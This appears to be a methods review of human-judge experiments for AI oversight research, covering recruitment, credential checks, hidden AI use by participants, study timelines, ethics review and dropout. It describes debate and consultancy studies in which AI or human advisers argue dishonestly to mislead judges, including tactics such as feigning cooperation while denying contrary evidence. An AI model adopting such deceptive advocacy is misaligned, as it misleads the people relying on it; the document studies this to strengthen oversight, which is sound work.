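Researchers can also hire specialists without a contractor firm through Upwork, a general marketplace for freelancers. GPQA used it to find people who had a PhD or were working towards one. Freelancers have public profiles with past jobs and clients' ratings, and a researcher can interview them, try them out on a small task and hire them again. This suits long, individual work, such as writing an answer key, better than a study that needs a hundred people for ten minutes each.

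Expert panels are better for short tasks. Ling and colleagues used one to recruit finance and business professionals for their comparison of company briefings, without searching for each person separately. But researchers depend on the panel's description of its members, and a category such as "finance professional" covers people with very different knowledge.

University departments can supply judges whose affiliation is easy to confirm, who may work for little money, and who can come to a room at a fixed time. Lin's PhD students and Robinson's undergraduates are examples. Clubs are useful for finding people with particular skills, which is why Michael and colleagues recruited from New York University's debating team. But students at one university tend to be similar in age and education, and some may know the researchers or guess what they hope to find.

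To recruit senior specialists in narrow fields, researchers usually have to approach people individually. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews written by human experts and AI models for 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and the scientists judged whether each one was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. This is similar to writing an answer key, because it requires someone who can tell a real flaw from a plausible complaint.

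Kim and colleagues began with cold emails describing the project and the time it would take. Interested scientists received a list of ten papers and picked those they felt qualified to assess. They had at least a month to complete each assessment. Recruitment ran from September 2025 to April 2026 and reached 25 institutions. The final group had 23 faculty members, 7 research scientists, 6 postdoctoral researchers and 9 PhD students.

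The researchers also chose papers to fit their scientists, including a paper only if one of the scientists worked in its subfield. The final set had 38 papers from the physical sciences, 30 from the biological sciences and 14 from the health sciences. A set of questions built this way covers the subjects in which scientists answered the email, which may not be the subjects where people most need help overseeing AI.

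One criticism shows why the match had to be so close. An AI reviewer complained that a particle physics paper did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. A scientist from another field might well have considered this a serious flaw. The specialist explained that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps such details internally and that authors are not normally expected to release them. The AI reviewers' most common weakness was missing a field's customs, which the scientists noted in 54 comments.

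The scientists spent 469 hours on 109 assessments, or about 4.3 hours each. The paper also gives an average of about three hours per paper, but the higher figure is safer for budgeting similar work. Money may not have been the main reward. The paper has more than fifty authors, including people at a radio astronomy institute and a heart institute, so many of the scientists were probably credited as co-authors.

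Nobody trained these scientists or tested them on practice items. For 27 papers, a second scientist assessed the same criticisms, and the two agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, 88.0% on whether the evidence was sufficient, and 59.9% on how much the criticism mattered. Much of the 85.8% could arise by chance, because the scientists called most criticisms correct. Two people who each marked 89% of criticisms correct at random would agree on about 80% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gwet's AC1, which handles lopsided answers differently, was 0.82. Even well-matched specialists disagreed on some items, so a careful answer key needs time for experts to discuss their disagreements.

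### Friends, mailing lists and open calls

Open recruitment costs little, and researchers with no budget can still learn something from it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, recruited through Instagram, LinkedIn and WhatsApp, mostly among the author's friends, classmates and their contacts. Even close acquaintances often ignored the request. Only 21 people completed the writing part, which took much longer than the judging part. In the judging part, 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons, each time picking which of two short texts a human had written. Friends will do a few quick comparisons, but a debate experiment takes far more time.

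Velutharambath and colleagues advertised their survey on social media and mailing lists and emailed researchers who had recently published papers. Over seven months, 401 people opened it and 155 gave usable answers. Most of the 155 were early-career researchers, and 56% worked in Europe. An open call attracts people already interested in the subject, which was reasonable for a survey of researchers but is riskier for a study of how well the public judges AI, since volunteers who follow AI news may know the tactics persuasive models usually use.

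### Checking credentials

The weakest evidence of expertise is a participant's own statement. Platform filters often start from such statements, and people have a reason to claim whatever gets them paid work. Researchers can reduce the temptation by not advertising what they are looking for, and by asking about it again later in different words. The COVID-19 study asked again by following Prolific's vaccine question with its own longer survey. Pretending to be a vaccine sceptic may be hard to keep up over five sections of questions, and it is harder still to pass as a chemist if some of the questions are about chemistry.

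An approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted, is easy to check but doesn't measure expertise. It mainly shows that earlier clients found no reason to refuse payment. Referrals are more informative because someone who knows the candidate has vouched for them, but the researcher has to trust the person or firm making the referral. Khan and colleagues accepted Pareto's vetting but dropped nearly a third of the workers after testing them.

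Academics are the easiest specialists to verify. A researcher can confirm their identity and field in a few minutes from a university web page, an institutional email address and a list of publications. Researchers who recruit by cold email have usually seen these before making contact. Many countries also have public registers of doctors and lawyers. For consultants, engineers and others without a register, the researcher may have to rely on a CV, an online profile or an interview.

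Even a genuine degree doesn't guarantee knowledge of the question at hand. Kim and colleagues let the scientists decide which papers they could assess, which is sensible when candidates know their field better than the researchers do. This is riskier with contractors paid by the hour, who lose work whenever they admit that a question is beyond them. A paid trial, such as the one Recchia and colleagues used, tests the skill directly. But somebody competent has to mark it, so a team with no expert in the subject needs to find one reliable specialist before it can test the others. If the trial is unsupervised, candidates can now also ask an AI model to do it for them.

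### Participants who secretly use AI

Undisclosed AI use is especially damaging in an oversight experiment because a judge who copies a chatbot's verdict on a debate turns a test of human judgment into a test of the chatbot. If an expert uses a chatbot to write an answer key, the researchers may end up marking one model's answers against another's. Judges can also hide their AI use easily, because a judgment is often just a click and a percentage, with no writing style to reveal it.

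How often participants use AI to write their answers depends heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 US participants about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, switches between browser tabs, and any text that participants copied or pasted. From these records and the answers themselves, they estimated that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had used AI to write at least one answer, compared with over 80% on MTurk. Screening by approval history did not prevent this, since all participants had approval rates above 98% and the MTurk workers also needed at least 100 approved tasks.

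These are estimates, because Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used AI. They also could not separate people who asked a model for the whole answer from those who only used it to correct their grammar. Earlier studies they cite give figures between the two extremes. In one, 34% of participants in an online survey admitted using AI, and another estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used it when asked to summarise a text. The drone survey took only five or ten minutes and paid $15 an hour. A debate judge has much more to read, and so more to gain from a chatbot's summary, but doubling the survey's length had little effect on AI use.

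In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 respondents with relevant experience had noticed AI-written answers in their own data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which may mean that less experienced researchers had missed some. Nine of all 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in the survey itself, though nobody had told them not to.

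The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they detected no AI use among 50 participants. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the rate was already below 10% without the request. Warning people that their work will be checked may add little. Tabach gave all the writers a chatbot and told about half of them that a detection tool would scan their work. Both groups submitted text that was almost entirely copied from the chatbot, with average overlap scores of 0.95 for the warned writers and 0.98 for the others, where 1 is an exact copy. But the writers were allowed to use AI and faced no penalty, so a clear ban might have worked better.

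Technical barriers to AI use have mixed results. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for one group on MTurk. This reduced AI use, but the quality of the answers fell, perhaps because some workers who could no longer paste made little effort. A determined participant can also get around the block by photographing the screen or retyping the text. A language model can pass ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. Open-ended checks worked better, because people using AI tended to answer a simple question in a recognisably different way.

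Recording judges' behaviour is the most promising way to detect chatbot use in judging experiments. Large pastes and repeated tab switches are better evidence than prose style, which is difficult for both human readers and automatic detectors to assess. Researchers have to tell participants about the recording and get their consent, as Xu and Malkin did. It also helps to require a written explanation with each judgment, as Khan's team and the COVID-19 researchers did, because typing leaves a trace that a click does not. Even so, a judge who reads a chatbot's advice on a phone and then types an explanation in their own words will leave nothing unusual in the log.

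AI agents that can operate a web browser may make this harder. Xu and Malkin found no participants using them in the summer of 2025, before such agents were widely available. When they tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people. It is therefore worth asking respondents directly whether they are AI, which takes almost no effort, although later agents may be less likely to disclose it.

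Researchers also need to decide in advance what to do about suspicious answers. Among the 44 respondents who had noticed AI use in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 57% excluded the answers, 39% rejected the submissions, and 16% withheld payment. Another 30% took no action against the workers. Refusing to pay is hard to justify when the only evidence is a hunch about writing style, and it may punish somebody who writes well. Xu and Malkin avoided this risk by paying everyone regardless of suspicion, though paying for answers that will be thrown out adds to the cost of each usable judgment.

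Supervising judges in person is the safest option. When Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers, they did not see the students browse other websites, which online participants often did. For a study that needs only a few dozen judges, a university room with a researcher present may be more useful than a much larger online pool.

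## How long does a study take, from first pilot to last judgment?

Of the two debate studies with the most detailed timetables, one took nearly a year and the other about three months. Judging took up only a small part of each. The rest of the time went to settling the rules, building software, scheduling several people to work at the same time, and finding questions the judges had not already seen.

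### A year at New York University

Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilot to their final results. They began piloting in autumn 2022 and collected data from February to August 2023. They attributed the length of the study to the complexity of the design, the engineering and the logistics.

In the pilots, the researchers first played every part themselves, then ran full trials with members of the university's debating team. They used these pilots to settle the rules for length, penalties and turn-taking. In one version they rejected, the judge stayed out of the conversation while the two debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters could not tell whether they had dealt with a point, so they kept returning to it. Nobody cleared up the judges' basic confusions. Honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had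 been.

The pilots did not catch every problem. The researchers set the penalty for an extra round low enough that a judge at 90% confidence should continue if another round would add even two percentage points. Judges still stopped early, and a quarter of the wrong judgments in human debates came after a single round. The researchers suspected that the effort of judging another round also put judges off, which they had not included in their calculation.

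All nineteen participants were university employees during data collection. Twelve were undergraduates from the debating team with at least a year of competitive experience, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' training in Jewish legal argument. Everyone both debated and judged. For each story, two or three people usually read the text and the others judged. The researchers drew several questions from each story to make better use of the debaters' reading time. Each story produced about three human debates on average.

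Participants could log in and take a turn whenever they liked, but the researchers also asked them to work at set times each week. In a three-round debate, the turn passes from one participant to another eight times. If each handover took a day, one debate would take more than a week, and by the end the judge might have forgotten how it began. When everyone is online together, they can finish the same debate in an afternoon.

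The researchers estimate that each human debate took about two person-hours in total. At that rate, the 154 human debates took roughly 310 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over seven months and 19 people. This total excludes the consultancies, the debates between AI models, and the work of training, supervising and motivating everyone.

The study produced 413 sessions:

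| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

The main result is the ten-point gap between the two human conditions (p = 0.04). If the protocols were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about 4% of the time, so the result only just meets the usual 5% standard. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for human consultancies.

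### Late additions and changing staff

A comparison is cleanest when the same people work under every condition during the same period, but Michael and colleagues could not arrange this. They developed consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection, and added the AI debaters in July. They also hired different people over the spring and summer as students became available or left, and some participants worked much faster than others. The human debates and the consultancies therefore differed in when they took place, who judged and who argued, as well as in protocol.

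This could have favoured either protocol. By June the judges had months of practice with the stories and the software, which should have helped them in consultancies, but all of that practice was in debates and consultancy was new to them. The researchers held regular feedback sessions to close this gap, but could discuss a story only after everyone had finished with it, to avoid giving away the plot. In the sessions, judges learned to ask a consultant for evidence against the other answer, and dishonest consultants learned to look cooperative while denying that any contrary evidence existed.

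Accuracy also depended a good deal on the individual judges. The two most accurate, both members of the research team, were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. Without those debates, accuracy in human debates falls from 84% to about 79%. The drop shows how much the result could change depending on who was available to judge, but 79% is not a fair estimate of what debate achieves, because the same two people also judged other sessions.

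To account for the changing mix of judges, the researchers used a statistical model that gave each judge a separate level of skill. The gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy remained, with a p-value of 0.0487. The model's estimates imply that a typical judge is about 86% accurate in human debates and 75% accurate in human consultancies. This handles the differences between judges fairly well, but the model has no term for the debaters or the date, so it can't rule out that the people arguing in the summer were better or worse than those arguing in the spring.

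The researchers could have avoided the problem by having all four conditions ready at the start and assigning sessions to them at random, but they would have had to wait until July to collect any data. They said they were trying to gather as much data as they could given their engineering time, their participants' availability and their own foresight, which seems reasonable for the first study of its kind. A group repeating the study now would have less excuse for starting before all the conditions are ready, because the protocols and software already exist.

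### Live sessions and fixed transcripts

Most of the scheduling trouble disappears when AI models do the debating. In the interactive sessions run by Khan and colleagues, the judge could start at any hour and waited 30 to 60 seconds for the models to write each round. In their static sessions, judges read finished transcripts and didn't have to wait.

Khan and colleagues' timetable was correspondingly short. Between 9 November 2023 and 26 January 2024, they ran ten experiments and collected 3,834 judgments of debates and consultancies, plus 480 from people who saw no arguments. That is more than nine times as many sessions as the NYU study in less than half the time, not counting two weeks of training and filtering the judges. The format was only partly responsible, since they also had a pool of workers from an outside firm, while the NYU team relied on students with classes to attend.

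The speed let them correct mistakes before the main experiment. They spent the first five weeks on seven small trials, most of which tested one or two changes. On 15 November they switched to a newer model, and the next day they tried instructions that encouraged the debaters to clash more. At the end of the month they compared short arguments with long ones. In December they gave consultants twice as many words per turn as each debater, to rule out longer transcripts as the only reason debate was winning. They then started the final test, running all four protocols side by side for four weeks. The NYU team made similar discoveries while it was already collecting its main data.

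A judge who reads a fixed transcript can't ask questions. Khan's judges were no less accurate this way in debates, and there was no significant difference between static and live consultancies. In the static consultancies, a language model asked the questions and the human judge read the exchange afterwards. Asking questions ought to matter more in consultancy than in debate, because nobody else will challenge the adviser. In 74% of the wrong consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

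This result seems to conflict with the NYU pilots, where leaving the judge out made debates worse. But the NYU debaters also decided when to stop, whereas Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, partly because the NYU judges had tended to finish too early. Fixing the length may have provided much of the benefit of involving the judge. The result also comes from debates about short stories, where the judge understands every word of the arguments. A layperson reading a debate about protein folding may need to ask what a term means, which a fixed transcript doesn't allow. Fixed transcripts are probably good enough for stories, but a study in a specialised subject should check in a pilot whether they work.

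Carro and colleagues went further and gave each judge a single debate, so nobody could carry over knowledge or suspicion from an earlier one. But this made every judge a beginner, so the results don't show what people could do with practice. The 200 transcripts were generated in advance. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge had at most 600 words to read. Some scheduling was still necessary, because in some of the experiments several judges discussed a debate before deciding and had to be online together.

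Studies without debates can be simpler still. In the first experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 192 people asked GPT-4 about difficult questions. In the second, participants checked the model's written answers by doing research online. Neither experiment needed a second person present. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 people on Prolific answered an average of 18 items each in about 53 minutes. Together they gave about 7,600 answers in about 380 hours, not much more time than the NYU participants spent on 154 human debates. The answers are much weaker evidence about oversight, since each took about three minutes and involved no opposing arguments. But a researcher who can test an idea this way first will learn much sooner whether a live study is worth organising.

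### The supply of unseen questions

Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story, so that no judge would already know the plot. This worked well, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. But with this rule, a project can run out of questions while it still has money.

Khan and colleagues were left with only 200 questions for their human judges, partly because they filtered more strictly than QuALITY's creators had. They kept a question only if every careful reader, not just most, had chosen the correct answer, and if the answer depended on more than a sentence or two of the story. They then read each question themselves and removed those that stopped making sense with only two options, such as questions with "all of the above" as an answer. For tests with model judges, they could use 691 questions and take up to five from one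 story.

Every trial run reduces the supply of unused questions. The seven preliminary trials and the final test used 191 questions in total, three-quarters of them in the trials. Testing a new instruction on human judges uses up 16 or 32 questions, which can't be shown to the same judges again.

Each judge can judge a story only once, so with 50 unseen stories, ten judges can make at most 500 judgments, however long they work. Hiring 50 judges would raise the limit to 2,500. Carro and colleagues needed only 100 items for 507 judgments because nearly every judgment came from a new person. Studying what experienced judges can do requires many questions because the same people judge repeatedly, whereas a study of what the public can do needs many people.

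Short stories are also unusually convenient because knowing one doesn't help a judge with the next. Michael and colleagues warned that judges become more familiar with a topic as the work continues, so in other fields it may be difficult both to write suitable questions and to find people who know little enough to judge them. Carro and colleagues avoided this by writing their own questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. They wrote ten narrower questions under each topic, with a true and a false claim at both the general and the specific level. This took a lot of careful writing for only 100 items, and a judge who sees one question on a topic may already know too much to judge the other nine.

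### Two pilots that ended a project

Programming seemed like a solution to the shortage. Non-programmers don't learn to program by judging a few debates about code, and large collections of programming problems already exist. In 2024, researchers from the same NYU group tested whether non-programmers could answer coding questions with the help of debating models. Judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, one correct and one made up by GPT-4, and had to decide which output the program would produce. They could use a search engine, but on average visited less than one website per session.

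The group ran two pilots with five non-programmers each. These judges had already worked on Khan's experiments, so they needed little new instruction. Each judged two debates and two consultancies, for 20 sessions per pilot.

For the first pilot, the researchers used fairly easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo. The model could not argue competently for the wrong output, so its lies were too easy to spot. They then moved to job-interview-style problems and replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus. They also gave the models a step-by-step record of what the program did. The model defending the wrong output received a version that another copy of Claude had altered to support its case. This helped only slightly. Both the honest and dishonest models made obvious mistakes on the harder problems, and Claude refused to cooperate if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone.

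The researchers stopped after these pilots. Debate is supposed to protect non-expert judges from advisers who can fool them, so the experiment needed such advisers. In these pilots the judges did well even in consultancies, which left debate no problem to solve. The researchers rightly did not count this as evidence against debate, since the experiment never created the situation it was meant to test.

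The debaters failed, and a larger recruitment budget would not have helped, because the judges were available, briefed and working, and there were plenty of questions. Forty sessions with people who already knew the routine were a cheap way to find this out, though some of it could have been done for even less. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers judge debates themselves, without knowing the answers, while developing a protocol, because this quickly exposes debaters who concede, repeat quotations or ignore their opponents.

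Newer models argue much better, but some of the difficulty remains. Carro and colleagues still required each AI debater to stick to a consistent overall position, because they were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards agreement and express the same view in different words. Any team planning a long study should read a batch of its models' dishonest arguments before booking judges.

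### Ethics review and contracts

Published timetables tend to start with the first pilot, so they leave out the paperwork required beforehand. University researchers generally need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, before running experiments on people. An IRB normally approves a particular protocol, so a team that wants to add a condition or change what participants do may have to submit an amendment and wait. This slows the kind of improvisation that Michael and colleagues describe, which also complicates the statistical analysis.

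Some studies that use expert judges don't need full IRB review. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written replies to messages describing mental health problems. The study was exempt from IRB review on the grounds that the psychiatrists were professional consultants evaluating AI-generated text, not research subjects. The team also wrote all of these messages itself, so no real patients were involved.

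The same reasoning should cover a chemist who writes an answer key, since the researchers want to know about the chemistry rather than the chemist. It would be much harder to apply to a debate judge, whose accuracy, confidence and mistakes are the data. Even the psychiatrists are a borderline case. Jafari and colleagues interviewed each one for 45 to 60 minutes about how they made their decisions, and the paper is largely about why they disagreed, so a different board might have seen this as research on psychiatrists. Researchers also have to request an exemption, so a team can't assume that calling its experts consultants will save the time.

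The experts' own work still took time despite the exemption. Each psychiatrist attended a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the rating scales, then scored all 360 replies on eight qualities, for a total of 2,880 ratings each. They still disagreed badly, most of all about replies concerning hallucinations, suicide and self-harm. Jafari and colleagues thought a longer session might have made the scores look more consistent without removing the underlying differences in clinical approach. A team planning an answer key in a field like this should allow time to find out whether the experts can agree.

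Contracts also add a hidden delay. The NYU participants were all university employees, so each new student needed another appointment, and the team had to hire again as people's availability changed. Khan and colleagues dealt with only one firm. Neither team reports how long its hiring or contracting took, and Jafari and colleagues give no figure for their review or their consultants' contracts. The estimate of three months or a year therefore starts at the first pilot, and anyone planning a study from these papers will need to ask their own university how long it will take to reach that point.

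## How many participants drop out, and how does that affect the results?

Attrition, the loss of recruited participants before they finish, varies widely even among studies that require weeks of work. In one study, 3 of 70 freelancers left during the first wave of a long fact-checking job. In another, 23 of 66 researchers left during a three-month project. The effect on the results depends more on who leaves and which group they were in than on how many people leave.

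### Two ways of buying judges

*Confirmation bias* recruited people differently for two experiments that involved similar work. The researchers paid strangers on Prolific for about an hour each in the first experiment, and hired freelancers for weeks of work in the second after trying them out.

The 192 Prolific participants lived in the UK and answered four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a first estimate, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final probability. They knew the model was right most of the time. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

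Each participant received £18.16, or £4.54 per judgment, and the 768 judgments cost about £3,490 before platform fees. The median participant spent 29 minutes on the questions, 18 on the tutorial and 18 on reasoning tests at the end, so more than half of the paid time was spent on tasks other than judging.

Attrition changed who the judges were before the main experiment began. The researchers started with a 20-person pilot, open only to Prolific users who had taken an earlier reasoning test and had no professional experience of medicine or law and no knowledge of Lojban. So many people from the earlier test failed to return that the researchers opened the study to any UK user with a computer and an approval rate of at least 97%. They also moved the reasoning tests into the main session and dropped the restriction on professional experience.

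For the second experiment, the researchers recruited UK freelancers on Upwork who had completed a miniature version of the task. A project manager or the lead researcher had checked that they were prompt, committed and cooperative. The 106 who finished answered 48 questions each over several weeks, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online while recording their screens. A randomly chosen half also received guidelines from GPT-4 listing things to look up that might reveal whether its answer was wrong.

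The researchers recruited in two waves and changed the terms in between because they were unhappy with the first instructions and incentives. Everyone earned $17.50 per question. In the first wave, people could earn another $100 by summarising their reasoning. In the second, the summaries were compulsory, and the researchers paid $20 for reading the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. At the 75% accuracy typical of that wave, the bonuses for correct answers came to about $500 a person.

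| | Prolific | Upwork, first wave | Upwork, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 192 | 67 | 39 |
| Questions each | 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Total judgments | 768 | 3,216 | 1,872 |
| Time per question | 7 min (median) | About 20 min of research | About 20 min of research |
| Pay per judgment | £4.54 | $17.50–$19.58 | About $28 |

Across both waves, the Upwork judgments cost about $22 each and between $110,000 and $116,000 in total, excluding fees and the trial task. At $1.25 to the pound, a Prolific judgment cost about $5.70, roughly a quarter as much. Pay per minute of judging was similar. Prolific participants earned about 78 cents for each minute they spent on the questions, and the first Upwork wave earned about 88 cents for each minute of research. Participants who answer only four questions are cheap to hire, but researchers have to spread the cost of each person's tutorial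 over those four answers.

Neither group did better than the AI system it was checking. The Prolific participants were right 71% of the time after questioning a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. On Upwork, the group with guidelines scored 73% and the group without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, including the wrong ones. The researchers say these null results apply only to the simple methods they tested, which did not include multi-round debate.

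### Three dropouts and a substitute

The researchers planned to recruit 70 people in the first wave and 36 in the second. Three of the 70 dropped out, so the researchers recruited 39 for the second wave to keep the total at 106. They had chosen that total to give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers out of 48, so replacing the dropouts preserved the study's statistical power.

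A loss of 4% is very low for work that takes weeks, but it slightly understates how many people left. The researchers allowed substitutes, and at least one participant handed the work to someone else. That place counts as completed, although the trial task tested the original freelancer and may not have tested the substitute. Screen recordings show what happened on the computer, but not who was using it. One substitute among 106 can hardly have changed the averages. There would be more reason to forbid substitutes in a study of how individual judges improve with practice.

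In the first wave, people with the guidelines did worse, scoring 72% against 74% (p = 0.027). Could the three dropouts have caused this? Suppose that 35 people started in each group. Using the rounded averages, there are two extreme cases in which the gap would vanish if everyone had stayed:

- All three left the group with guidelines, and would have averaged about 95%.
- All three left the group without guidelines, and would have averaged about 51%, which is little better than guessing.

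None of the 106 people who finished scored as high as 87.5%, and very few scored below 58%, so neither case is likely. A less extreme version could still have moved the p-value above 5%. Researchers can do this calculation whenever they know how many people dropped out, and it is most reassuring when few did.

In the second wave the gap reversed, with 75% for the group with guidelines and 74% for the group without (p = 0.54). Better incentives may have removed the harm, but the new terms also let people stop early if they were sure of the answer, whereas people in the first wave had to fill the remaining time by checking more of the AI's claims. The second wave was also smaller, and a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the two waves' results do not differ significantly. The researchers assigned people at random to groups within each wave, which makes the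 comparison inside each wave fair, but they did not assign people to waves at random, so nobody can tell whether the pay, the instructions, the people or chance made the difference between waves.

The group without guidelines scored 74% in both waves, even though the second wave earned around $10 more per judgment. Extra money for correct answers may help keep people in a study, but there is little sign that it made these participants better judges.

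Participants who stay in a study can also leave gaps in the data. Nine of the 106 did not answer questions about their English and their experience of law, medicine and invented languages, so the researchers had to exclude them from one planned analysis. The researchers then repeated the analysis without those questions, this time including the nine, and found the same pattern.

### When dropouts bias a comparison

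Dropout that is unrelated to how well people judge only shrinks the sample, which makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. Bias appears when the people who leave differ from those who stay, and when this difference varies between the groups being compared.

Suppose a study assigns 100 people to judge debates and 100 to judge consultancies. Half of each group are strong judges who are right 90% of the time, and half are weak judges who are right 60% of the time, whichever protocol they use. Both groups should score 75%, so the correct finding is that the protocol makes no difference.

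| Who leaves | Debate accuracy | Consultancy accuracy | Apparent benefit of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | 75% | None |
| 20 debate judges, 10 strong and 10 weak | 75% | 75% | None |
| 20 weak judges from debate only | 78.75% | 75% | 3.75 points |
| 20 weak judges from each group | 78.75% | 78.75% | None |
| 20 weak judges from debate, 20 strong judges from consultancy | 78.75% | 71.25% | 7.5 points |

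A comparison can be unfair even when both groups lose the same number of people. The largest error in the table comes from a study that lost exactly 20 from each group. With 1,000 people in each group and the same pattern of dropout, the false benefit would be just as large, and the smaller p-value would make it look more convincing. Recruiting replacements restores the numbers, but if weak judges find debates exhausting, the weak replacements will leave too.

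Even equal dropout in each group can distort the result if the protocol helps some people more than others. If debate raised weak judges from 60% to 70% and did nothing for strong ones, its true average benefit would be five points. If 20 weak judges then left each group, the measured benefit would be only 3.75 points, because many of the people who benefit would be gone.

Excluding participants can have the same effect as participants dropping out. In the Prolific experiment, the researchers removed and replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension checks. They registered these rules in advance, so they could not adjust them to improve the results. But the time rule could still affect the two groups differently, because participants who saw arguments for both answers had more to read. A careless person in that group might take more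 than two minutes to skim the page, while an equally careless person in the other group would finish sooner and be removed. Researchers can avoid this problem by basing exclusions on behaviour before the groups diverge, such as performance in a shared tutorial.

### A study that lost a third of its experts

Dropout was much higher in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, which gave researchers three months to carry out an idea from a person or a language model. The study took on 66 people after screening their profiles and interviewing candidates, but only 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Those who finished worked 103 hours on average, several times the roughly 16 hours of research that the Upwork freelancers did. The job was also harder to fit around other work, because each project had to end in working code and a four-page paper.

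Expert reviewers gave the finished projects based on human ideas an average overall score of 3.97 out of 10, and those based on AI ideas 3.41. With each idea counted once, this difference was not statistically significant. If all 66 people had finished, the margins of error would have been about a fifth narrower.

It is harder to tell whether the losses also caused bias. The design gave some protection, because participants chose a topic, received a random idea within it, and did not know whether a person or a model had written it, so they could not leave simply because an idea came from AI. They could still leave because an idea was bad. One participant found the assigned idea too vague to carry out, so the researchers ended that project and excluded it. An idea that nobody can execute arguably deserves the lowest score, 1 out of 10. Including that score would have lowered the AI average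 to 3.31 or the human average to 3.82, depending on the idea's source, and neither change is large.

The researchers say the other 22 people left for various personal reasons. These may have been unrelated to the ideas, but people whose experiments were going badly may also have been more likely to put other commitments first. The people who finished also differed between the groups. Those with AI ideas rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.4 out of 5 and had a median of 118 citations, compared with 2.9 and 36 for those with human ideas. Chance could easily produce such differences in a group of 43, but so could dropout, if the less experienced people found AI ideas harder to carry out and gave up on them.

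The study's main finding is less exposed to this problem because it compares each idea's score on paper with its score after the work was done. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones (p = 0.004). An idea that looked weak from the start would have scored low both times, so losing it would make little difference. Losing ideas that looked good and then failed would matter more, and if those were mostly AI ideas, the true gap between the two declines would be larger than the published one.

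An oversight study can use the same approach by recording each judge's accuracy on a few questions before assigning a protocol. If judges later drop out, the researchers can check whether the weaker ones left one group more often than another.

### Paying people to stay

The simplest way to keep participants is to ask for less of their time, but studies of experienced judges can't do that. Some researchers instead hold back part of the payment until the work is finished. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* offered a $600 completion bonus, and several participants later turned their projects into papers. A third of the participants still left, though more might have left without these rewards.

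Bonuses along the way give people a nearer target. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), experts who had a PhD or were studying for one ranked AI agents' attempts to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper. For each task, they read the paper, inspected the code and results of three or six attempts, and justified their ranking. The researchers paid £150 per task, plus a £125 bonus after the fifth task and another after the eighth. An expert who stopped after four tasks earned £600, and completing a fifth added £275. An expert who completed eight earned £1,450, or about £181 per task.

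Twenty experts produced 117 rankings, almost six each. The basic payments came to £17,550, and the bonuses can't have added more than £5,000. Nineteen people took part in one set of comparisons and eleven in another, so ten of the twenty did both. That is encouraging for such demanding work, but Falck and colleagues had no group without bonuses, and £150 a task might have been enough without them. The bonus scheme gives people a reason to stop after the eighth task, when there are no more bonuses to earn. It also rewards the number of tasks completed, so researchers still need another way to check that the later rankings are as careful as the first.

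The Upwork experiment kept 96% of its first wave without a completion bonus. Judges were paid for each question they finished, so they wouldn't lose weeks of earnings by leaving, and the full set paid $840, a substantial sum for a freelancer. The trial task probably mattered at least as much, because it removed unreliable people before the researchers assigned anyone to a group. Attrition at that stage can't bias the comparison, although it makes the judges less typical of the public. On Prolific, the researchers had failed to get people to return after an earlier task, but there they had no working relationship with participants and were offering much less money.

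Some dropout can be prevented at almost no cost. Prolific times out participants who take too long, so the researchers promised to pay anyone who finished within 24 hours and told participants how to get back into the study. The Upwork freelancers could spread their questions over as many sittings as they liked.

### Experts who do not want to work without AI

To find out whether AI assistance helps judges, researchers need a comparison group that works without it. Such a group may be getting harder to recruit. The best evidence of this comes from two studies of programmers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

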